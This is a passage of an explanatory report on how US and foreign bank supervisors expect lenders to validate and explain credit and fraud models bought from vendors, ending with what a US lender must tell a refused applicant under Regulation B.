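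Part of a validator's work is to assess the model's conceptual soundness, meaning how well the developer designed and built it. This includes the choice of method, the assumptions, the selection of data and the developer's own tests. For example, if a provider trained a credit model only on loans made in good years, a validator would ask whether it would remain accurate in a recession.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. If a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 10% probability of default, about 100 should default. Suppose 150 do. If the defaults were independent, the total would exceed 130 by chance only about once in a thousand times. The bank then has to find out whether the model is at fault or whether, say, a recession has raised defaults everywhere. It can't recalibrate a model it doesn't control, but it can adjust the output itself, for example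 by treating a predicted 10% as 15%. This adjustment is called an overlay.

Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products, data or markets change. For a model bought from a vendor, the bank also has to watch for unannounced new versions.

Validation generally comes before a model's first use. A new model has no record at the bank, so the bank has to test it on past cases. It can send two-year-old applications through the API and compare the scores with whether the borrowers repaid, but this works only if the provider scores the applications with data from that time. If the provider looks up today's credit bureau records, they may contain the defaults the model is supposed to predict, which would make the model look much better than it is.

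The agencies make an exception that lets a bank use a model before fully validating it in circumstances such as an urgent business need. A bank might do this with a new fraud model if a new kind of card fraud is spreading. Sound practice is then to pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform the relevant people of them, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. For example, the bank might send the model's alerts to analysts instead of letting it decline payments automatically. The agencies set no deadline for completing the validation.

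### Explanations as evidence of conceptual soundness

SR 26-2 mentions interpretability only once, in the passage on conceptual soundness. The agencies write that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, but interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models "may be more practical" for others.

This makes sense for machine learning. An analyst chose the features and the form of each relationship in a traditional credit regression, and a validator can ask why. The training algorithm makes those choices in a boosted-tree model, so there is little theory to review and the validator learns more by checking how the finished model behaves. Eight queries to the invented credit model show that missed payments raise the probability of default by 10 to 26 points in every combination. A lender would expect an increase, so the validator would want to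 know why if the probability fell in some combinations. For benchmarking, the bank could run its old scorecard on the same applicants and examine those on whom the two models disagree.

The agencies don't define "interpretability measures", so it isn't certain that the term covers post-hoc methods such as SHAP. It probably does, because banks have few practical alternatives for explaining a boosted-tree model.

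"Practical" is also weaker than "sufficient". The agencies next ask for critical analysis of the quality and extent of the developmental evidence, and an explanation computed from queries doesn't count as such evidence. It can show that a model responds sensibly to missed payments, but not that the developer tested it on loans from a recession.

The instability of individual explanations matters somewhat less for this purpose, because a validator looks for patterns across thousands of applicants. Averages are steadier than one person's top three reasons, provided the software draws new reference applicants for each person.

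### When the provider withholds code, data or method

In SR 26-2, the agencies accept that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology because parts may be proprietary, but they say the principles of model risk management still apply. The bank or an outside party should validate the product. Sound practice includes understanding the model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, followed by monitoring and outcomes analysis. If the provider customises the model, the bank should also document, justify and evaluate the adjustments.

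So a bank may not receive the development data but should still understand them. This is possible because a provider can describe its data without handing over any records. It can state which lenders and years the loans came from, how it defined default, and which applicants it left out. But no number of queries can establish those facts, and the bank depends on the provider for some part of almost every task:

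| Task | What the bank can do with queries and stored scores | What it needs from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Check the direction and size of feature effects; compare the model with another | Reasons for the design; sources, dates and exclusions of the training data; results of developmental tests |
| Outcomes analysis | Compare scores with repayments or confirmed frauds | For tests on past cases, added data as they stood at the time |
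| Monitoring | Follow changes in scores and accuracy; resend a fixed set of applications | Notice of new versions and of changes in the added data |
| Review of customisation | Compare scores before and after, if both versions are available | A list of what changed and why |

The 2011 guidance was more specific. It told banks that they might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking when a vendor didn't allow full access to its code. Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs and observing how the output responds, which a bank can do with only API access. The guidance also told banks to require evidence from vendors of how they had developed and tested their products.

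The new guidance doesn't mention sensitivity analysis or tell banks to require evidence from vendors. It keeps benchmarking, but as an option for any model. Banks may still use sensitivity analysis, and the sentence on interpretability measures gives some support for this, since partial dependence and KernelSHAP both work by changing inputs. The bigger loss is probably bargaining power, because banks can no longer cite a supervisor's instruction when they ask a reluctant vendor for evidence and can only cite "sound practice".

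The reference to outside parties suggests one way to examine a model that its provider keeps secret. An independent validator could examine it at the provider's premises under a confidentiality agreement, and several client banks could share the cost. Each bank would still have to check the model on its own customers, because a model that works well for a national card issuer may work badly for a lender to farmers.

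Much of the rest depends on the contract, including the bank's rights to send test cases and to receive notice of new versions. US agencies cover such arrangements in separate guidance on third-party risk, issued jointly in 2023, which addresses planning, due diligence, the contract, monitoring and termination. On 11 September 2026 the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration asked for comments on a new version (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). They also issued a statement on community banks' dealings with core service providers, the companies that run many banks' account systems. Until the agencies adopt the proposal, a bank negotiating a contract still has to work from the 2023 text.

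### What happens if a bank departs from the guidance

SR 26-2 states that it sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. In a footnote, the agencies add that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

A newer rule affects how much that footnote allows. The OCC and FDIC narrowed their supervisory standards with a rule on unsafe or unsound practices, according to the *September 2026 Regulatory Update* (2026) from Ncontracts, which sells compliance software. The rule also covers "matters requiring attention", which are examiners' formal demands for correction, according to *FinReg Focus*, a newsletter from the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars. A bank that receives one must correct the problem and present the matter to its board. Examiners can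 issue one on a lower standard than the "likely" threshold for an unsafe or unsound practice, so they can step in earlier. They can also issue one for an actual violation of banking law.

An examiner cannot criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance by using a bought-in credit model without validating it. But if the model seriously underestimates defaults across a large part of the bank's lending, the examiner may have grounds to issue a matter requiring attention, even before the problem amounts to an unsafe practice. If the bank's refusal letters give the wrong reasons, it may have broken consumer law even if it validated the model carefully.

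### Is the flexibility a good idea?

The agencies mainly argue that similar models can present different risks at different banks, so a practice that works for one bank may not work for another. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also favours lighter oversight of low-risk uses of AI, as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026). A fixed list of tests would make validators spend time on models that have little effect on decisions.

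Another argument against detailed rules is that researchers are still improving explanation methods, and FinRegLab's comparison of commercial tools found none that did best on every task. If the agencies had required SHAP with a certain number of samples in 2021, banks might now be producing explanations that nobody would choose. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that even without such rules, examiners already have some tools for making sure these systems operate safely.

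Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that some state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. The attorneys general object mainly to the exclusion of systems that act with some independence, and their objection is weaker against the treatment of an ordinary credit score.

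For scores bought from a vendor, the more serious objection is that voluntary guidance gives a bank little reason to press the vendor before something goes wrong. Most respondents to the UK regulators' 2026 survey relied on their vendors' assurances and contracts. A US bank that does the same faces no criticism for departing from the guidance, and it may lend on a faulty credit model's scores for a year or more before outcomes reveal the fault.

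The flexibility seems reasonable for a low-materiality model, and for a large bank with its own validators. It is harder to defend for a small bank that uses one purchased model for most of its consumer loans. The agencies' exception for smaller banks depends on whether they have many complex models or unusual activities. This bank may have neither, even though a fault in that model could affect most of its lending.

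### Generative AI and "super intelligence"

The April guidance, SR 26-2, applies to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. It therefore covers an ordinary fraud or credit model, whether that is a scorecard, boosted trees or a neural network that returns a score. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies describe both as novel and rapidly evolving, and leave the choice of controls to each bank's risk management.

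The guidance can apply to only part of a product. If a fraud service uses boosted trees to calculate a score and a language model to write a summary for the analyst, the guidance covers the score but not the summary. An error in either could lead the analyst to block an honest customer's card.

In April the OCC also said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including the kinds their guidance excludes. Such a request collects views without setting expectations. In September, PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) still described generative AI as outside the federal guidance on model risk.

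On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its own examiners a framework for AI in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies that US law had called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and potential, rather than machines that surpass human intelligence. The framework has sixteen components, from data governance to internal audit.

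SR 26-2 remains the main document for an ordinary fraud or credit model, including a bought-in score, even though the OCC lists credit decisions and fraud detection among the activities its framework covers. A footnote explains that the April principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the framework is "more applicable" to generative and agentic systems. An OCC examiner may still take ideas from the framework when reviewing an ordinary model.

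Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when it classifies the risk of a use. The others are the consequences of the decision, whether it can be reversed, the impact on customers and finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, provenance, permissions, and dependence on other systems. A bank might therefore give a model that is hard to explain a higher risk rating and stricter controls, but it would not have to reject the model. The list also includes harm to customers, which SR 26-2 considers mainly in terms of its cost to the bank.

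The OCC suggests that classification may depend on a system's potential consequences, how much agency the bank gives it and how closely people oversee it, rather than its technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. Similarly, a plain scorecard that automatically refuses applicants may need stronger controls than a neural network that only sorts an analyst's alerts.

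The OCC's framework for bank examiners creates no new obligations. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess their own use of AI against it. Even so, Morrison Foerster considers it a useful guide to what examiners may look at, including testing, human oversight and vendor management.

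### State examiners and smaller banks

On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the umbrella organisation for state agencies, released a resource to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the resource contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Unlike SR 26-2, the resource covers generative AI.

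These agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. CSBS's *Annual Report 2025* lists 3,472 of these banks, with a little over $8.38 trillion in assets, or about $2.4 billion each on average. That total is only enough for about 280 banks with $30 billion each, so more than nine in ten must fall below the $30 billion threshold in the federal guidance. At many small banks that buy their models, a state examiner may be the first official to ask detailed questions about those models.

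Those questions may begin with where the bank uses AI. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026), published on 25 November, reports that state examiners may ask this, and that if the bank says it uses none, they could still ask which vendors and programs it relies on and which tools staff may use, and ask for records of what has lately changed on its platforms. The bank may be unaware of some uses, because staff may be using generative tools without permission or a vendor's routine update may have added AI to existing software.

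The records of platform changes are especially useful for a model behind an API. If a bank does not know when its provider last changed a credit model, it cannot show that an earlier validation and its explanations still apply to the current model.

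## What do supervisors outside the United States expect?

Supervisors outside the United States disagree about whether a bank may use a model it has bought but cannot fully understand. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared supervisors' positions in a September 2025 paper, using the model risk guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. They wrote it for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that helps supervisors apply financial standards. The Canadian and US guidelines have changed since then.

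All of these guidelines cover third-party models, and a bank generally has to meet the same requirements for a model it buys as for one it builds. Only a couple mention explainability by name. In the rest, the need for it follows from other duties, which nobody can carry out well for a model that nobody can explain. Directors have to understand the bank's models well enough to challenge them, documents have to set out each model's theory, assumptions and limits, and validators have to judge its design.

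Under the guidelines, banks should also examine riskier models more closely, and a model that is hard to explain will often be rated high risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that explainability then matters most for the models that lack it.

### Opposite answers from the UAE and Japan

The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates has the strictest rule. Its November 2022 standards say that a bank must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand the model. In its November 2021 principles, Japan's Financial Services Agency concedes that a bank may have to validate such a model using the best information available.

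Suppose a bank in each country wants to use the same boosted-tree credit model. The provider offers a ten-page description of its method and scores through an API, but no training data. Each bank submits 10,000 past applications, compares the scores with actual repayments and tests how changing each feature affects the scores. The Japanese bank could probably complete its validation with this evidence, as long as it had asked the provider for more information and recorded what it could not check.

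The Emirati bank would have to decide whether it fully understands the model. If full understanding means tracing how the model arrived at each score, almost no model behind an API would qualify, nor would many that banks build themselves. If it means knowing the model's purpose, data, method and weaknesses, a good description and thorough testing might be enough. The central bank also wants the methodology to be clear to everyone with a stake in the model. A provider could make it clear without handing over the model's parameters, but a ten-page document that doesn't describe the training data probably wouldn't be enough.

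The Emirati rule gives a bank leverage in negotiations because a provider that refuses to explain its model loses the sale, but this works only if the provider cares about the sale. A global fraud-detection company may prefer losing a few customers in a small market to explaining its model, and those banks would then have to use a weaker one. The Japanese rule avoids this problem but sets no obvious minimum for the information a bank must have. If the provider supplies nothing, the best available information is whatever the bank can learn from queries.

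### The UK: the same standards for bought-in models

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect on 17 May 2024. It sets expectations for banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Many smaller banks, which have more reason to buy their models, are therefore outside its scope. Firms outside the scope may still follow it if they find it useful.

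Under SS1/23, a bank rates each model for materiality and complexity. When rating complexity, the bank may consider how interpretable, explainable and transparent the model is, particularly if the technique is new. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects a model to carry more risk if it is hard to explain in non-technical terms or if its output is hard to predict from its input. Poor explainability can therefore lead to stricter and more frequent validation, but it doesn't rule a model out.

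A bank with only API access to a model can still test whether people can anticipate the model's output. It could ask its underwriters to predict whether each of 50 changes to an application would raise or lower the score, then submit the changed applications to the model and count the correct predictions. If the underwriters get 27 right, they are doing little better than guessing.

When a bank uses a vendor's model, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects it to satisfy itself that the model has been validated to the bank's own standards, verify that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, and validate its own use of the model, including by monitoring results on its own customers. The bank can do most of the third task with queries and repayment records, but it needs evidence from the vendor for the first two. Most firms in the UK regulators' 2026 survey relied on vendors' assurances,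 which would probably not be enough.

SS1/23 sets a lower documentation standard for vendor models. Documentation should normally let an independent expert understand how a model works and replicate its results, but for a vendor's model it only has to be detailed enough to validate the bank's use of the model. The vendor can therefore keep the model's parameters secret, but not the facts that determine whether the model suits the bank's customers.

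One of those facts is the model's operating boundaries, the authority's term for the range of the data used to estimate the model. A bank should record these boundaries and assume that the model is riskier outside them. If the provider trained its model on loans of up to £25,000 and the bank uses it for loans of £40,000, the API will still return a score, but the bank can't tell from that score that the training data included no loans that large.

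SS1/23 also goes further than the US guidance by asking firms to consider applying parts of the framework to complex decision rules that are not models but materially affect business decisions. A provider's elaborate fraud rules could fall into this group.

### A British warning about SHAP and LIME

In October 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority shared its current thinking on machine learning with banks' risk officers. Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), warn that techniques such as SHAP, LIME and partial dependence are likely to mislead users about which features matter and how a model behaves, because these techniques assume that features are uncorrelated, which is rarely true of real data.

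The evidence is a test by two of the authority's researchers, Ivona Cickovic and Andrea Serafino, on data for which they knew each feature's true importance. They applied four explanation methods to four kinds of model, which gave 16 rankings. Only five put the most important feature first. In three of them, the feature in second place was actually 35th or 36th in importance.

These errors are large, but some may come from the models rather than the explanations, as in Alonso and Carbó's tests on artificial data. The test gives good reason not to use SHAP to find out what causes default. A bank that buys a model usually wants to know what the model responds to, and the test is weaker evidence that SHAP gets this wrong.

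Other points in the slides also apply to bought-in models. Some banks' policies rated every machine-learning model as at least medium in complexity, but their inventories listed such models as low. Six months between checks may be too long for a model that recalibrates itself. Because a model can deteriorate abruptly, banks should consider having an approved fallback model and, in extreme cases, a kill switch. Many small updates can add up to a large change, so it helps to track them together.

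SS1/23 remains in force, and the Prudential Regulation Authority has widened its use. Under the authority's *LIAF01/26* (2026), firms with approved capital models have had to assess how they manage their stress-testing models against SS1/23 since 16 April 2026. The Bank of England (2026) reported that most participants in three roundtables with banks and insurers saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules, and several praised SS1/23 as pragmatic. But participants also thought the traditional emphasis on a model's inner workings was untenable for increasingly complex AI, and several wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring outcomes. Their main concern was generative and agentic AI, so their argument is weaker for a credit model with thirty features.

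### Canada: no exception for black boxes

Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published its final guideline on model risk, *Guideline E-23*, on 11 September 2025, according to the law firm Dentons. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, in proportion to their size, complexity and risk. Until then the older version applies, which covers only deposit-taking institutions, as Mondaq notes.

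The new guideline addresses explainability at almost every stage of a model's life. A bank proposing a model that uses advanced techniques should consider how explainable the model needs to be and whether a black box calls for alternative controls. The required level may vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy, the law and the effect on customers. Independent reviewers then check whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use. Before the model goes live, the bank reviews the required level again and gives the explanations to the people who need them.

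OSFI's draft expected validators to ensure that the relevant stakeholders could understand a model, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. The final wording ties the standard more closely to the model's purpose. OSFI also lets a bank approve a model with known weaknesses if other measures compensate for them, or if the people responsible for the model justify its use. The second option seems lenient because it requires no compensating measure.

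Canadian firms asked for more leniency over bought-in models and mostly did not get it. Munipalle, in the letter accompanying *Guideline E-23*, sets out their requests and OSFI's replies:

| What firms raised | OSFI's reply |
|---|---|
| Time to validate a vendor's update after it goes live | No grace period, but a bank may adopt an exceptions policy that allows limited and specific uses before validation is complete |
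| Vendors that refuse to share enough documentation | No allowance; the bank has to make sure it gets adequate documentation |
| Lighter development requirements for third-party models, with more review instead | No reduction |
| Third-party black boxes | No exception; each bank designs its own controls to suit its appetite for risk |
| Models that the vendor itself gets from another company | The bank's review should include the models that feed into the one it buys |

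The refusal of a grace period matters most to a bank with API-only access. If the provider replaces its credit model, every new application immediately goes to a version the bank has not reviewed. The bank could negotiate a contract requiring the provider to keep the old version running for, say, 60 days while the bank tests the new one. Otherwise it would need an exceptions policy that, for example, restricts the new version to small loans and sends larger ones to underwriters.

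The last row of the table could also require a good deal of work. A credit model bought from a provider may use a credit bureau's score as a feature, and that score comes from another model whose workings the provider may not know either. The bank would at least have to find out whether the bureau's score is an input and whether the provider notices when the bureau changes it.

Supervisors in Canada and the UK take a similar position. A bank may use a model it cannot fully explain, but it must still validate the model even if the provider keeps its workings secret.

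### Switzerland and Singapore: explainability by use

The Swiss supervisor FINMA issued guidance on AI on 18 December 2024. CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law, describes explainability as one of the guidance's key points for banks. FINMA is concerned that people cannot critically assess results they cannot understand, explain or reproduce. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that FINMA looked more deeply at explainability when a firm had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. In those cases, FINMA wanted to know what drives the results and how the system behaves under different conditions.

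A bank can use the kinds of query described earlier to investigate both and to check that results are reproducible. When a bank outsources AI, FINMA looks for additional tests and controls, and contract terms that specify who is responsible.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore began with principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. Under these, people should be able to ask about, appeal and request a review of decisions that AI makes about them. In a 2024 paper it warned that limited transparency from outside providers can make generative AI harder to understand and explain. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, with a 12-month transition period once it issues them. Under the proposal, firms would need controls in areas including explainability and third-party risk, in proportion to the risk of each use.

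Neither supervisor sets a single standard that every third-party model must meet. A model that sorts an analyst's alerts could therefore need much less explanation than one that refuses loans, even if both come from the same provider and use the same technique.

### The EU: duties on the provider too

The guidelines described so far apply only to the bank, which has to get what it needs from the provider by contract. The EU's AI Act, which is binding law throughout the EU, also places duties directly on the provider. The heaviest duties apply to systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

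That class includes AI systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, but the same entry in the Act excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The class would therefore include the model that scored the loan application but not the one that scored the £480 card payment. It would also exclude a model that scores only companies. Whether it includes a plain scorecard is less certain, because Crisanto and colleagues warn that broad definitions of AI can unintentionally capture basic statistical models that financial firms have used for many years.

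If a bank changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, the bank takes on the provider's duties. This applies when a bank buys a fraud score and uses it to judge whether applicants will repay. The bank could hardly carry out those duties with API-only access, because they include documenting how the system was designed and trained.

The provider of a high-risk system must make the system transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret and properly use its output. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. Where appropriate, the instructions must include information about the training data and performance for particular groups. Where applicable, they must also describe features of the system that help explain its output.

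These duties would give many banks more information than they get now, but not full access. The provider keeps its detailed technical documentation ready for the authorities and does not have to give the bank its code or parameters. The phrases "where appropriate" and "where applicable" are also open to interpretation. A provider might say that its system has no explanatory features to describe, which would leave the bank to rely on the general duty of transparency.

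The bank, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. Before first using a credit-scoring system, the bank must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. A refused applicant may have a right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act and under EU data protection law.

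The duties for high-risk credit systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that the EU agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. In the meantime, banking law and the terms the bank negotiated with its provider continue to apply.

The European Banking Authority, which develops common rules for EU banks, compared the EU's AI Act with banking and payments law in November 2025. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, although banks would have to do some work to combine the two sets of duties. Because the two have different aims, a validation report might show that a model predicts defaults accurately, which is mainly what banking law requires, but not whether it treats disabled applicants worse, which matters for the assessment of fundamental rights.

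### Models that set a bank's capital

Supervisors are more demanding when a model helps set how much capital a bank must hold, because an error could leave the bank with too little to absorb its losses. In 2001, when the Basel Committee, which sets global banking standards, first planned to allow internal models, it warned that a black box gives no confidence in a bank's risk estimates if staff do not understand it well.

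The European Central Bank revised its guide to internal models in July 2025 and added expectations for machine learning. It accepts machine-learning models if they are adequately explainable and perform well enough to justify their complexity. The European Banking Authority had advised banks in 2023 to avoid unnecessary complexity. At least one large bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, has used machine learning to calculate its capital for credit risk, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues.

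Capital models must produce results that are "plausible and intuitive". The Dutch supervisors have pointed out that a machine-learning model may fail this test because a counterintuitive result can be the better estimate. A bank would need strong evidence to defend such a result from a model it had bought. If the model gave people with one missed payment a lower probability of default than people with none, the bank would want to know whether this reflected real behaviour or a peculiarity in the provider's data. Repayment records from its own customers might settle the question, but only if it had enough of them.

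These rules do not apply to a purchased score that the bank uses only to approve loans, but they matter if the bank also uses the score in its capital model, which would then depend on something the bank cannot inspect.

### Trading explainability for performance

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think that supervisors could rule out models that would help banks manage risk if they apply the existing guidelines strictly. They propose that, for important decisions, banks should normally use either a model that people can interpret directly or sufficiently informative explanation techniques, preferably several. Developers would also have to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones under a range of conditions. These proposals are personal views and do not commit the Bank for International Settlements.

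A supervisor could then grant a waiver to a model that falls somewhat short of the standard for explainability. The paper sets several conditions:

- The model performs unambiguously and significantly better than simpler ones.
- The gap in explainability is limited, given how risky the use is.
- The bank adds safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether the outputs are stable and repeatable, better control of data, human oversight, and circuit breakers that stop the model automatically in extreme situations.
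- Where a failure could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank is ready to stop using the model quickly.

Under the waiver, good performance could make up for some missing explainability. This goes further than the European Central Bank's position on capital models, which requires both adequate explainability and good performance.

For capital models, the paper suggests a more limited compromise. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain types of risk and exposure, or set a stricter output floor, which is a minimum for the risk that a model can report relative to a standard method. Suppose the standard method gives a loan portfolio €100 million of risk-weighted assets, the figure from which supervisors derive required capital, and a complex model gives €55 million. If the bank must hold 8%, the model lowers its required capital from €8 million to €4.4 million. A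 floor of 72.5%, the figure in the Basel III standards, would bring the requirement back up to €5.8 million, and a floor of 85% would bring it up to €6.8 million. (Basel III applies its floor to the bank's total, and the 85% is only an illustration.)

A floor like this limits the damage if the model underestimates risk, even if nobody learns why it did. It also reduces the bank's benefit from an accurate model. It does not help a customer whom the model wrongly refuses, because it affects the bank's capital but not the lending decision.

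### Objections to the waiver

The proposal's assumption that complex models often perform much better is doubtful for consumer credit. The simpler models that Schwartz and colleagues trained did about as well as boosted trees. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Canadian work that also casts doubt on whether complex models are always more accurate, and the Prudential Regulation Authority told banks that simpler techniques may be the better choice where machine learning adds little. A bank that can get nearly the same accuracy from a scorecard does not need a waiver.

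Even when a bought-in model is better than a bank's old scorecard, the bank can find this hard to prove. Suppose the two disagree about 1,000 past applicants. The scorecard approved 500 whom the new model would refuse, and the bank knows how many of them repaid. The scorecard refused the other 500, whom the new model would approve, so the bank never lent to them. The bank therefore has evidence on only half of the disagreements, unless it lends to some of the second group as an experiment or buys data on how they repaid other lenders.

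CDBF is rightly cautious about the condition that the explainability gap be limited. The paper gives no unit for measuring this gap. A bank could report how often its explanations change from run to run, or how many refused applicants would have been approved after correcting the stated reason. But two banks could choose different measures and each conclude that its own gap was small.

Human oversight may also be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider it more important to keep overall accountability with people. An underwriter who sees a score of 590 and no reliable reason for it has little basis for overruling it unless she has other information, such as payslips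 showing that the applicant's income was entered wrongly.

Circuit breakers are more convincing because they work without an explanation. If a credit model's refusal rate rises from 20% to 35% within a day, for example, a bank might switch back to its old scorecard. But the bank has to maintain that scorecard, and a fraud model that must return a result while a buyer waits needs a replacement that can take over immediately.

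Supervisors also disagree about how much to rely on explanation tools. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggested in July 2025 that insurers could make the use of a complex system conditional on tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising their limitations. Three months later, the Prudential Regulation Authority warned that such tools are likely to mislead. An insurer could therefore meet the association's suggested condition with charts that the Authority distrusts. Both bodies also recommend considering simpler models, which is probably the safer advice where a simpler model does nearly as well.

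Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables said that regulatory differences between countries raise costs and slow the adoption of AI. Several suggested that the Bank could bring financial and technology firms together to agree minimum standards for third-party AI providers. This might help small banks more than a waiver would, because a provider that can ignore one small bank could find it harder to ignore a standard that all its customers expect.

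### The rules side by side

The table covers the main documents outside the United States.

| Jurisdiction | Legal force | Explicit mention of explainability | Rule for third-party models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Central bank standards, November 2022 | Mostly implied; the method must be clear to all stakeholders | Unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand the model |
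| Japan | Supervisory principles, November 2021 | Mostly implied by duties such as validation | Validation may rest on the best available information |
| UK | Supervisory expectations since 17 May 2024, for firms with approved capital models | Yes, as a factor in a model's complexity | Validation to the bank's own standards; documents detailed enough to validate its use |
| Canada | Supervisory guideline from 1 May 2027 | Yes, at most stages of a model's life | Validation and monitoring in proportion to risk; no exception for black boxes or unwilling vendors |
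| Switzerland | Supervisory guidance, December 2024 | Yes, with more depth where a firm must justify decisions | Additional tests and controls; contract terms on responsibility |
| Singapore | Guidelines proposed in November 2025 | Yes | Controls on third-party AI in proportion to risk |
| EU: AI Act | Binding law; duties for credit scoring from 2 December 2027 | Yes, in the information that providers owe deployers | The provider must supply instructions; the bank must follow them and monitor the system |
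| EU: European Central Bank guide | Supervisory expectations for capital models, revised July 2025 | Yes, for machine learning | The bank remains responsible for the model |

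## What must a refused applicant be told?

A US lender that refuses someone credit has to tell her the main reasons, and a low score does not count as one. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it. In the EU, data protection law entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions about them, and newer laws on consumer credit and AI add similar rights. Unlike most guidance from bank supervisors, these rules are binding. They also protect the applicant rather than the bank, so they apply even when a loan portfolio is too small for its model to count as material.

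### The notice a US lender sends

Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation B, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to send a refused applicant an adverse action notice. The notice either states the reasons or tells the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, the lender has 30 days to reply. A company with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks.

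A lender must give specific reasons for refusing an applicant. It may not simply cite its internal policies or tell her that she failed to reach a qualifying score. If she scored 590 and the cut-off was 600, the lender has to tell her which factors led to the 590, and it cannot see those factors through an API.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see its connection with repayment, as with the age of a car. The CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough as a reason. A lawful notice can therefore look much like a provider's reason codes, provided the codes are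 correct.

The bank's own rules also affect what the notice must contain. If an applicant passes the provider's score but an underwriter then refuses her, the reasons must come from the underwriter's review. If her score falls in a grey band between passing and failing and the underwriter refuses her, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. If the bank automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, the notice must name the bankruptcy. The bank therefore needs an explanation of the model only when the score contributed to the refusal.

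### Compared with whom?

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a credit scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. Either way, the reasons are the factors on which she falls furthest below that average.

Suppose a scorecard has a pass mark of 120 and an applicant gets 95 points:

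| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 35 | 43 | 8 | 55 | 20 |
| Credit utilisation | 25 | 38 | 13 | 40 | 15 |
| Account history | 35 | 41 | 6 | 45 | 10 |
| Total | 95 | 122 | 27 | 140 | 45 |

Missed payments are the top factor when the refused applicant is compared with everyone. When she is compared with people who narrowly passed, utilisation ranks first, because many of them have also missed a payment and hers does little to set her apart.

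The two methods differ only in the reference group. A scorecard adds up separate points for each factor, so a factor's Shapley value against a group is the applicant's points for that factor minus the group's average. The shortfalls in the table are therefore Shapley values with the sign reversed. As in the invented credit model, the first reason changes because the reference group changes.

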